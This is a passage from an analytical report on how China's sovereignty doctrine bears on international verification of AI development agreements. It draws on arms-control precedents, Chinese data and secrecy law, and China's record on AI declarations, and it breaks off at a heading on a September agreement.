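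It therefore matters who supplies the monitoring technology. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A tracking feature required by Washington would be an uninvited check, but a device that engineers from both countries had examined would not be.

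The verification technology is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based checks and the attached devices until research has advanced substantially. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the more effective methods will take at least two years to develop. If China refused to rely on these methods today, that could be a sound engineering judgement, regardless of its views on sovereignty.

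Proposals for on-site inspection differ greatly in who decides the methods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests starting with trial audits and inspections of data centres. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, with continuous on-site checks of all chip use at declared sites. A technical body would choose the methods and could update them. They might include rerunning declared work to check the declaration, or limiting the numerical precision of chips. By signing, China would therefore agree to methods it had not yet seen.

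The draft compares its continuous checks to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear sites and to American meat inspection, in which slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is on site. The IAEA comparison is closer to what the draft would require of China, because meat inspectors work for the same state that governs the slaughterhouse.

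An international body with the power to halt training would conflict most directly with the doctrine. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes one scheme in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop development elsewhere by withholding its key. Beijing could halt an American run as easily as Washington could halt a Chinese one, but China would still lack the independence it claims in choosing its path of AI development. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If China's approval were always necessary, China would keep its independence, but the body could do little about a Chinese violation.

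### A declared training run, step by step

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, sketches an agreement that combines several of these commitments. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covered. The agreement would forbid larger runs unless the developer declared them and allowed monitoring. Daley wants to give each government warning of what the other is doing, without capping what either may build. That suits China's doctrine better than a cap would, because each country keeps its choice of development path.

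Suppose the agreement is in force and a Chinese company plans a run above the threshold at a data centre in Guizhou province. Under Daley's scheme, national law would set the duties of developers, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters, so Beijing itself would order the company to declare the run. This would raise no sovereignty objection, because Beijing would be exercising its own jurisdiction.

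The threshold could still cause trouble, because it will become outdated as developers learn to do more with less computation. China would keep an equal say in the rule if both governments had to approve any new figure, but if technical staff could lower the figure themselves, China would have to follow a rule it had never accepted.

Once the run begins, the data centre produces records that show whether anyone has altered them. A secretariat that the two countries govern jointly receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. Joint control satisfies the demand for equality. But the records leave China's exclusive control, so Beijing could object that this infringes its jurisdiction over data. Daley would let the inspected side check what the secretariat had collected, kept and disclosed, which would address much of that concern.

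If the records do not match the data centre's power use, the secretariat might ask for managed access, a visit under rules that let the host shield equipment and information unrelated to the suspected violation. The sovereignty objection is strongest here, because foreigners would enter a Chinese facility over a suspicion that China may reject.

China's 2021 submission forbids access to another state's infrastructure without permission, but does not say whether a state can give permission once, in a treaty, for all later visits. If it can, a Chinese official who turned the inspectors away would be breaking the treaty and could not use the doctrine as an excuse. If China must agree to each visit, it could delay the inspectors until the training run was over. Daley wants a rapid challenge process because a system that discovers a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied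 the model "provides information, not a warning". The agreement would therefore need to secure permission in advance, at least for a limited number of visits.

Finally, the two governments have to respond if the inspectors find a violation. Daley suggests stricter inspection or a suspension of market access, with the consequences agreed beforehand. China often complains about economic pressure, but Wuhan University and its partners called in 2020 for "corresponding sanction measures" against states that impose long-arm jurisdiction or undermine others' sovereignty online, so Chinese scholars accept penalties in some cases. The two governments would find it harder to agree on who decides whether a breach has occurred. If they have equal votes, either can block a finding against itself. A neutral chair could break the tie, but then an outsider would make the final decision.

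The company might also move its run to a data centre in Malaysia. Daley acknowledges that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips. China claims jurisdiction over some activities abroad, so it could still order the company to declare the run. But helping Washington write rules for Malaysia's data centres without Malaysia's agreement would contradict the July 2026 position paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which says that "no country should unilaterally impose rules on others".

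### Sovereignty and consent

China could accept every step of such an agreement without abandoning its doctrine, because making treaties is an exercise of sovereignty. The classic authority for this is *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

In March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores to the Polish naval base at Danzig, arrived at the Kiel Canal. German officials refused to let it through, citing their country's neutrality in the war between Poland and Russia. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Britain, France, Italy and Japan took the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice. Germany argued that letting such cargoes through would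 mean giving up its rights as a neutral, which were an essential part of its sovereignty and which it could not renounce in advance.

The court rejected this. It accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but denied that signing one means abandoning sovereignty. "The right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty", it wrote. Wang Chung-hui, a Chinese jurist, was one of the twelve judges.

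On this reasoning, an inspector who enters a Chinese data centre under a treaty uses a right that China has granted. The 2021 submission is compatible with this and also calls for states to cooperate in good faith. Even a body with the power to halt training would be lawful if China had agreed to it. But the judgment does not give China a reason to agree, and states are free to refuse treaties.

The case is also an awkward precedent for *free* consent. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power, under the threat of renewed war. China refused to sign because the treaty gave Germany's former rights in the Chinese province of Shandong to Japan. Chinese governments have also long condemned the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers forced on the country in the nineteenth century. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997, partly supports their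 view. It voids treaties obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but has no such rule for economic pressure. If China accepted inspections to regain access to American chips, the treaty would probably be valid, but a later Chinese government might still call it unequal.

China's doctrine therefore gives it strong grounds to object to checks that others impose or that apply to China alone, but much weaker grounds to object to reciprocal checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that an international AI agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. China could object to that agency's inspections as it does to the rules of other exclusive groups. It could not object to Daley's agreement on the same grounds, because Chinese inspectors would have the same rights in Texas as American inspectors in Guizhou.

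Even if inspections are reciprocal, the parties must still agree on how many to allow. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a complete ban, partly for other reasons, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. But the Soviet Union, which had often objected to on-site inspection, was by then bargaining over the number. A Chinese objection on grounds of sovereignty might likewise turn into a negotiation over the frequency, timing and extent of inspections.

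In the Wimbledon judgment, the court said that a clause limiting sovereignty should be read narrowly if its meaning is in doubt, but never in a way that contradicts its plain terms. A vague promise to "facilitate appropriate access" would therefore leave China free to argue that almost any visit was inappropriate. Negotiators who want rapid inspections should specify in the text how quickly inspectors may enter, which records they may see and what the host may hide from view.

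A right to withdraw would also make the agreement easier to accept. Finke includes preserving sovereignty among four tests for how an AI agreement should relax its limits, and expects states to be more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Finke suggests letting a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the other parties would have some time to respond if a rival outside the agreement began to catch up. But a government could also give notice because it wanted to begin a forbidden run. Finke assumes that the main harm to a state that broke such an agreement would be to its reputation, and a lawful exit would reduce even that harm.

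### Chinese data and secrecy law

Even if Beijing agreed in principle to let foreigners test a Chinese model, Chinese law would restrict what they could see. Evaluators can run the simplest tests by asking the model questions. For deeper tests, they need the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and perhaps its training data and development records. Two sets of Chinese rules cover this material.

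Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021, nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021), the law does not identify which authority grants approval. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) explains that lawyers call this a blocking statute because it is meant to stop companies from simply obeying a foreign order.

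A private evaluator or a foreign safety institute is neither a court nor a police force, so Article 36 may not apply to it. A foreign regulator that could fine AI developers would be more likely to be covered. An evaluator outside Article 36 would still face China's separate controls on sending sensitive data abroad, some of which require approval.

The law gives special protection to "core data", which includes data related to national security, the economy, people's welfare and major public interests. A company that endangers national sovereignty by breaking the rules on such data faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.56 million at the time) and may lose its licence, with criminal penalties in severe cases. The definition is broad enough that officials could plausibly apply it to the weights of a leading model. Since China also applies the law to some handling of data abroad,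 foreign evaluators could still face penalties after taking a copy of the weights home.

State secrecy is the other obstacle. China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets (2024) covers secrets of science and technology, economic development and national defence, and lets the national secrecy authority add other matters. That authority has linked data to the doctrine by calling data security "closely related to national sovereignty", according to China Services Info's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks*. Officials might therefore classify a test result because of what it revealed. If evaluators found that a model could help disable a power grid, other governments would urgently want to know, but China would have an obvious reason to keep the details secret.

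The secrecy law mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, though foreign firms that deal with them also have to be careful. The 2024 revision also covers "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that this part of the law was aimed at government staff from the start, not foreign businesses. A consumer chatbot company may therefore be freer to talk to foreign evaluators than officials at a Chinese state laboratory, who would be the natural partners in any agreement between governments.

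Most of these rules require approval for disclosure rather than forbidding it, so Beijing could remove the obstacle if it wanted to. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may not use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, but that would do little to help a data centre manager who has to decide whether to hand over records. Before the first inspection, China would need to name the approving authority, list the data that inspectors may receive and authorise its release. Otherwise a challenge inspection could stall for weeks while officials in Beijing worked out who was responsible.

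Better technology would reduce the amount of data that needs approval. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has looked at the same possibility, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. For example, a secure computer inside China could run an agreed test on a model and release only the score. Chinese officials would then have to approve the release of the score instead of the model's weights, although a bad score might still count as a secret.

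Outsiders can test China's open models without a visit or anyone's approval, though such tests do not cover unreleased models or reveal much about how a model was trained. Testing the country's most capable models may become harder, because Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to them in July 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

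## How China has treated inspection in arms control

China's arms control record goes back to the 1980s, much further than its AI diplomacy. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, international inspectors had made 701 visits to Chinese sites under the treaty banning chemical weapons by the end of 2024. This suggests that China's view of sovereignty does not rule out foreign inspection. But China also fought to limit inspections under a nuclear test ban, and it refuses to negotiate with the United States and Russia over its nuclear arsenal.

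In some fields, China has accepted far more inspection than its general outlook on arms control suggests, so it helps to distinguish its practice from its thinking. According to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), China has historically valued broad declarations, rules of behaviour and self-control, while the United States has preferred numerical limits and detailed verification. Zhao (2022), in *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification*, examines both Chinese practice and mainstream Chinese thinking.

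### Civilian reactors

The IAEA applies "safeguards", which are checks that nobody is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but it does not require the five recognised nuclear powers, including China, to accept any.

China joined the IAEA in 1984. A year later its delegate, Zhou Ping, told the agency's annual conference that China would voluntarily place some civilian installations under safeguards "at an appropriate time". The offer surprised the other delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The Soviet Union had just had its first inspection, which left China as the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that had not opened any civilian plant. China's safeguards agreement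 took effect in September 1989, according to the IAEA's treaty records.

China has since offered 30 facilities for safeguards, including power reactors, research reactors and a uranium enrichment plant, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) lists only two Chinese facilities under safeguards in 2024, a power reactor and an enrichment plant. The other nuclear powers had between one and three each, so the low number probably reflects how the IAEA spends its budget more than Chinese reluctance.

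China was more selective about the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA devised after it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Under the standard protocol, a state gives the agency more information and allows "complementary access", visits at short notice to places outside the usual inspection points. China signed its protocol in December 1998 and in March 2002 became the first of the five nuclear powers to bring one into force. But the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace points out that China's protocol has no provision for complementary access. Russia's has none either, Britain's and France's have limited versions, and the American protocol is close to the standard form.

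These inspections do not put China's weapons at risk, because China decides which plants go on the list and the agreement lets it withdraw material from safeguards. China has therefore shown that it will host inspectors, but only where they are unlikely to find anything it wants to hide.

China has also invited foreign experts to examine its nuclear regulator. In July 2025 a team of 24 spent 12 days on a review that covered all facilities and activities, according to China Daily. A former chief nuclear inspector of the United Kingdom led the team. The IAEA said the team praised China's progress but encouraged improvements in areas such as safety inspections and emergency preparedness. The review concerned safety and China could ignore its advice, so it is more like an invitation to outside AI evaluators than an arms inspection.

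In a dispute over Australian submarines, China has argued for limiting the discretion of international inspectors. Under the AUKUS partnership, Britain and the United States are to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and Australia is negotiating the safeguards directly with the IAEA's staff. China wants all member states to discuss the arrangements and decide by consensus. Australia calls this politically motivated and says the agency has clear authority to negotiate with one member in confidence. China has strategic reasons to obstruct the submarines, so its argument may be partly tactical. But it would probably raise the same objection to an AI agency whose technical staff could change inspection methods on their own.

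### Chemical factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a better test because the same rules apply to every member and inspectors enter private factories. Many industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so governments must declare the plants that make or use them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations.

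Of the 701 inspections in China, 508 were at civilian industrial plants. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that no other member has received as many inspections or declared as many industrial facilities. China has received so many largely because its chemical industry is huge, and the same rules lead to more visits in a country with more facilities. Even so, Chinese officials and companies have accepted hundreds of visits by foreigners to working factories with trade secrets to protect.

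Besides these routine inspections, the convention allows "challenge" inspections, in which any member can demand a visit to any site in another member's territory. The accused state may shield unrelated secrets but cannot refuse the visit, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. When China signed the convention in January 1993, it declared that states should not abuse this procedure to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so China has never had to accept one.

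An incident later that year gave China a reason for its suspicion. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After the ship had spent weeks at sea, China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American experts advising the Saudi inspectors. The inspectors did not find the chemicals, and the United States refused to apologise. Chinese officials came to see the case as an example of a powerful state using its own secret intelligence to force an inspection.

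### The test ban

Negotiations on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests began in Geneva a few months after the *Yinhe* affair. The parties planned a worldwide network of stations to detect explosions by their shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces. A member could request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event. The negotiators disagreed about what evidence could justify a request and how many states had to approve it.

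The United States wanted members to be able to rely on both the international network and "national technical means", such as their own satellites and sensors. Throughout the talks, China opposed treating the two as equal, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank. China's objection had some merit because every member can see the network's data, but few have satellites that can watch a test site, so the states with the most advanced surveillance would have the most opportunities to accuse others. The opposing argument is also strong, since a treaty that ignored good evidence because a single state had collected it would be easier to cheat on.

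China did not get its way on what evidence could support an inspection request, but it did win some limits. A member may base its request on the network's data, its own data or both, provided it obtained its own data in line with principles of international law, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States". At least 30 of the executive council's 51 members must then approve the inspection, which is four more than a simple majority but fewer than the two-thirds China had wanted. According to CAPSS, the Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, said after the treaty's adoption that China was still dissatisfied with the approval procedure. He also regretted that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to no first use of nuclear weapons.

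China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 but has never ratified it. Neither has the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty cannot take effect until both countries and several other holdouts ratify it, and until then no country can demand an on-site inspection under it.

The monitoring network is already operating, however, and China has agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory. Ten stations exist, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says officials are still looking for a site in Beijing for the last one. Six have been internationally certified, the first in December 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty. The ministry also says China has been the second-largest contributor to the treaty's budget since 2020.

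Such a station is a useful precedent for devices that would record computing in data centres, because it is permanently on Chinese soil and collects data for an international body. But it picks up explosions all over the world and helps China detect tests by other countries. A device in a Chinese data centre would record only computing in China, so China would gain from it only if similar devices were running abroad.

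In February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. DiNanno said China had hidden such tests by "decoupling", which usually means exploding the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* quotes a foundation that examined the seismic evidence and "cannot confirm or refute" the charge. It also cites a 2012 estimate that decoupling in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so that a blast equal to 400 tons of TNT would register as 10 to 20 tons.

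China rejects the accusation. Weitz suggests in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* that China could respond by inviting an international inspection team. Inspectors might not find conclusive evidence years later, and an invitation would set the kind of precedent that China resisted in Geneva, where it opposed letting one state's accusation alone trigger an inspection. However, limiting inspections in this way also makes it harder for China to clear its name.

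### Biological weapons

China has asked for verification of the ban on biological weapons, which states agreed in 1972 without creating an inspectorate. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The United States was therefore more responsible than China for ending the most serious attempt to verify the ban.

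In November 2025 the Chinese government again called for a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". It also said it had nominated experts and laboratories for the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating the alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. This support has required little of China so far. Since the talks failed, China has not had to decide whether to let foreigners into particular Chinese laboratories under a protocol.

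China faced a similar decision over COVID-19, although that was a public health investigation and involved no arms treaty. In July 2021 the World Health Organization proposed a second phase of research into the virus's origins, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan. A Chinese deputy health minister rejected the plan, saying it defied common sense and science. The audits would have applied only to China and could have produced an embarrassing finding.

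### Nuclear arms talks

China's clearest refusal concerns its own nuclear weapons. In its April 2026 report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that it was "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia at this stage, because China's nuclear force was much smaller than theirs. The ministry argued that those two countries should first make deep cuts in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally binding manner".

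China has about 600 nuclear warheads, according to Pentagon figures reported in the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). US intelligence expects it to deploy roughly 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have several thousand. New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, including at missile and submarine bases.

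China's main argument against inspection is that it could expose a small arsenal to attack, rather than that it infringes sovereignty. A country with few weapons depends partly on its enemies not knowing where all of them are. If inspectors learned the locations, an attacker might hope to destroy the weapons in a first strike. Inspections could therefore hurt the weaker side more, even if both sides followed the same rules. The University of Technology Sydney (2025), citing the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, traces China's arms control tradition to its position as the weaker party in nuclear relationships since 1964.

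This argument weakens as China's arsenal grows. The Arms Control Association says that Beijing has used the special responsibility of the largest nuclear powers to avoid serious arms control discussions. Wu is more hopeful, arguing in an article summarised by Rust (2025) in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that China may soon trust its arsenal to survive an attack and so feel able to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks. Both could be right, because the build-up weakens China's excuse for avoiding talks while making it safer for China to join them.

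China takes a similar position on the material for nuclear weapons. It supports an "internationally verifiable" treaty to end production, but only if the treaty is negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus and has been deadlocked for most of the past thirty years. China is also the only one of the five nuclear powers that has not declared a halt to its own production. A treaty would bind all five equally from then on, but it would leave the United States and Russia with much larger stocks than China.

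China is more willing to share information that does not reveal where its weapons are. In 2009 it agreed with Russia to give advance notice of ballistic missile and space launches, and in 2020 the two extended the agreement for ten years. China also voluntarily notified the United States and other countries before it launched an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Two months earlier, however, it had suspended arms control consultations with Washington to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

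### The white paper of November 2025

In 2025, the State Council Information Office set out China's position across all these fields in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the government's first white paper on arms control in twenty years. The office wrote that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security interests. It argued that openness about intentions mattered most, and that China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first was "the most practical measure of transparency".

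Other governments can count missiles, but they cannot check a promise of this kind in advance. In the same paper, the office did call for verifiable reductions by the largest nuclear powers and for verification of the bans on biological weapons and on producing weapons material. China accepts the need for verification, but asks for it mainly where it would be an equal member of a large group or where others would be inspected first.

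The Chinese government is also preparing for the possibility that inspectors will have to check warheads. Inspectors would need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025), Chinese scientists have gained substantial experience in the concepts, methods and procedures, and Chinese experts took part in two UN groups on the subject. China would support a further expert group under the Conference on Disarmament if it worked by consensus.

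But the ministry insisted that verification "must be coupled to specific nuclear disarmament treaties". It warned experts not to create standard models or decide in advance what a future treaty would contain, even "in disguised form". The position is reasonable, because inspectors who count missiles need different access from those who examine warheads. China may also be cautious because a ready-made system would put more pressure on it to join.

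AI appears in the white paper's chapter on "emerging fields", after outer space and cyberspace. The State Council Information Office restated the principle of cyber sovereignty in the part on cyberspace. In the part on military AI, it called for human control of weapons, a UN-based framework and an end to "drawing ideological lines". It proposed quality controls and ways of responding to risks, but did not mention verification anywhere in the chapter. China and Russia also left verification out of the draft treaty against weapons in outer space that they have promoted since 2008, deferring it to a possible later protocol.

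Outside analysts mostly saw continuity. Rust thought China was unlikely ever to reveal much about its arsenal, but found hints that it might accept more voluntary measures to reduce risks. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* concluded that China's principles had less practical effect because they lacked operational detail and verification commitments. It added that China's preference for the UN makes it less willing to join smaller initiatives. According to the University of Technology Sydney analysis, China was more interested in equalising its nuclear relationship with the United States than in disarmament.

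The white paper does not make clear what verification China would accept for AI. China demands verification of biological weapons but has said nothing about verification of AI. Both positions are consistent with a government that waits to see what a treaty would require of it.

### When China lets inspectors in

The table compares the cases by who can start an inspection and whether the same rules apply to everyone.

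| Case | Who can start an inspection | Same rules for all? | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear plants | The IAEA, from China's own list | No, lighter for the five nuclear powers | Accepted |
| Declared chemical plants | The OPCW, as routine | Yes | Accepted |
| Suspected chemical weapons sites | Any member, unless three-quarters of the council objects | Yes | Accepted, with a warning about abuse; never used |
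| Suspected nuclear tests | Any member, with 30 of 51 council votes | Yes | Signed after seeking stricter limits; not ratified |
| Biological weapons | No system exists | – | Supports one in principle |
| Wuhan laboratories | The World Health Organization, by proposal | No, aimed at China | Refused |
| China's nuclear arsenal | No system exists | China says equal treatment would be unfair | Refuses talks at this stage |

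The first two rows are strong evidence that sovereignty does not rule out inspection. China is most comfortable with routine visits by an international body to sites China has declared. It is warier when another state can start an inspection by making an accusation, and it refuses when it is the only target or when inspectors could expose a military weakness.

China's acceptance of inspection seems to depend less on equal rules than its diplomats suggest, and more on the value of what inspectors might find. China accepted safeguards under rules that favour it as a nuclear power, and it disliked parts of a test ban that applied equally to everyone. A 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan is a partial exception. The five countries agreed to limit troops near their shared borders and to inspect one another's forces there. Those inspections involved the military, but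 they were reciprocal and did not cover China's nuclear weapons.

The closest precedent for inspecting AI is the chemical industry, where inspectors enter commercial sites that could serve military purposes. A Chinese AI company would have more to lose than a chemical company, because an OPCW inspector can check for a banned substance without learning how to run the factory, while an evaluator with a copy of a model's weights has the product itself. Tests that release only a score would therefore be much closer to the inspections China has accepted at its chemical plants than tests that hand over the weights.

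A list like the one China gave the IAEA would not work well for AI. Civilian reactors and weapons plants are usually separate places, so China could open the reactors to inspectors and keep the weapons plants closed. But the same data centre can run a shopping assistant and train a military model, and a company could move a forbidden training run to an unlisted site.

The test ban's procedures would also be too slow for AI. The council has up to four days to decide on a request, and inspectors should arrive within six days of the request. An underground explosion leaves radioactive traces for weeks, but a developer can copy a finished model abroad within hours. China would have to let inspectors in faster than it was willing to in 1996, when it was already worried about hasty accusations.

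China's rule that verification should follow a specific treaty would cause further delay if China applied it to AI. Engineers would have to wait for a treaty before designing the checks, but governments might not sign one until they knew the checks worked. Chinese scientists have studied warhead verification for years without a treaty that requires it, which suggests a way around this problem.

China also lags behind the United States in advanced chips, which could make it as reluctant to have its chips counted as its missiles. A count could show Washington how well its export controls are working, and inspectors might find smuggled American chips. Unlike a missile's location, though, the number of chips in a data centre would not help an enemy destroy them.

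## What China has accepted and refused on AI so far

Other governments have asked less of China on AI than they did on chemical weapons or nuclear tests. Since 2023 they have mostly offered it statements of principle, and it has accepted more of these than it has rejected. The table lists the main texts, except for declarations China drafted for its own conferences and the agreement that founded WAICO. The last column uses the earlier scale of commitments, which runs from shared principles to an international body that can halt training.

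| Date | Text | China's decision | Reason Chinese officials gave | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, military AI summit in The Hague | Endorsed | Nobody should seek military hegemony through AI | Shared principles |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | All countries have equal rights to develop and use AI | Shared principles |
| November 2023 | US-led political declaration on military AI | Did not endorse | None known | Shared principles |
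| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, drafted by the US | Co-sponsored | None known | Shared principles |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement, AI summit in Seoul | Did not sign | None known | Shared principles, with later work on risk thresholds |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity building | Proposed it | To narrow the gap between rich and poor countries | Shared principles |
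| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, military AI summit in Seoul | Did not endorse | No specific objection known | Shared principles |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Military AI calls for prudence | Shared principle |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Countries should share the benefits of AI | Shared principles |
| February 2026 | Declaration, military AI summit in A Coruña | Did not sign | None; officials restated China's principles | Shared principles |
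| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration on AI | Signed | None known | Shared principles |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel with the US | Agreed | Dialogue is part of stable relations | Incident notices |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Agreed, according to Washington | Absent from Beijing's account | Shared principle |

### Summits on AI safety

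Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The text suited China's view of sovereignty because it let each government classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

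Six months later, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, signed a ministers' statement agreeing to work out at what point the risks from an AI model would become severe. The statement was not binding and did not provide for inspections, so concern about sovereignty does not obviously explain why China stayed out. China may have disliked the format, since the leaders of the G7 and a few partners had adopted their own declaration the day before in a session without China. That would fit its objection to exclusive groups, but no Chinese official is known to have given this reason.

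In Paris in February 2025, China joined about 60 signatories of a statement on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and avoided harder questions of national security. A year later in New Delhi, China and the United States were both among the more than 80 signatories of another text. Because these texts required little of their signatories, China's choices are weak evidence of how it would respond to a more demanding one.

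### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI in 2023. More than 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". China and about 30 other governments attended but did not endorse it. The charge of exclusivity doesn't explain China's refusal well, because the summit was open to a large and varied group.

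The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, but China and the United States did not.

The Chinese foreign ministry did not explain the decision in its account of the summit. According to that account, Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the ministry's arms control department, called for weapon systems to remain under human control, for the UN to play its due role, and for countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage". He said China would develop military AI according to its own security needs, but would not enter an arms race and would be open about its policy. Li's principles overlap with those of the declaration, which included human responsibility for weapons that use AI, so the refusal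 is hard to explain from the principles alone.

In an article summarised by Geopolitechs, Jin Liang, a journalist at the *Beijing Daily*, gave reasons that the foreign ministry did not. Jin wrote that China doubted vague terms such as "responsible use" and feared that the declaration would entrench Western technological dominance. Jin added that some provisions might contain ideological bias, and that China, which was catching up in military AI, wanted to keep room for its own research and deployment and to protect its sovereignty and security from outside interference. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, so the article may well reflect official thinking, but Jin was not speaking for the ministry.

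Jin argued that the declaration was too vague to be of much use, yet restrictive enough to threaten China's military development. These reasons are in tension, but they could both be true if China expected other governments to turn loose principles into stricter rules later. Jin also argued that the United States stayed out because it prefers to make rules within its alliances. But France, Germany, Britain and South Korea all signed, so an American government with that preference would have had good reason to sign too.

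According to the article, governments would find it very hard to verify or enforce any rules on military AI because the systems are secret, and each worries that a rival would break its promises. These practical difficulties apply to both countries and would remain even if China gave up its views on sovereignty.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the statement in their public accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China agreed to the Lima statement although it was refusing to discuss the size of its arsenal and had suspended arms control consultations with Washington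 because of a dispute over Taiwan.

The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 promise by the three Western powers, which said that humans would control all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear weapons. Xi and Biden mentioned only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and recommended a counterattack, and a president approved it within minutes, the Lima statement would be satisfied because a human made the decision, even though no human had time to check the information behind it.

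Neither government can check whether the other keeps this promise, because an inspector would need to examine the computers and procedures that leaders use to order a nuclear strike, which are among the best-kept secrets of any nuclear power. The statement is still useful because it gives officials on both sides an agreed starting point, and a Chinese or American general who proposed automating the decision would have to argue against what their leader has said publicly.

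### The September agreement

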